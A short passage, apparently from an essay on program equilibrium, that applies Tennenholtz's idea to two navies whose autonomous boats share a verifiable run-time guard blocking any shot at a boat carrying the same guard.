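The last row is Tennenholtz's case, in which the navy needs no tests because it already knows how its own program treats a copy. Two navies with different boats might be able to use this approach if the only text they shared were a short run-time guard that checked every firing command last and blocked any shot at a boat with the same guard. Each navy could then keep its own network secret, but it would have to prove that the guard was in place and that nothing on the boat could bypass it.
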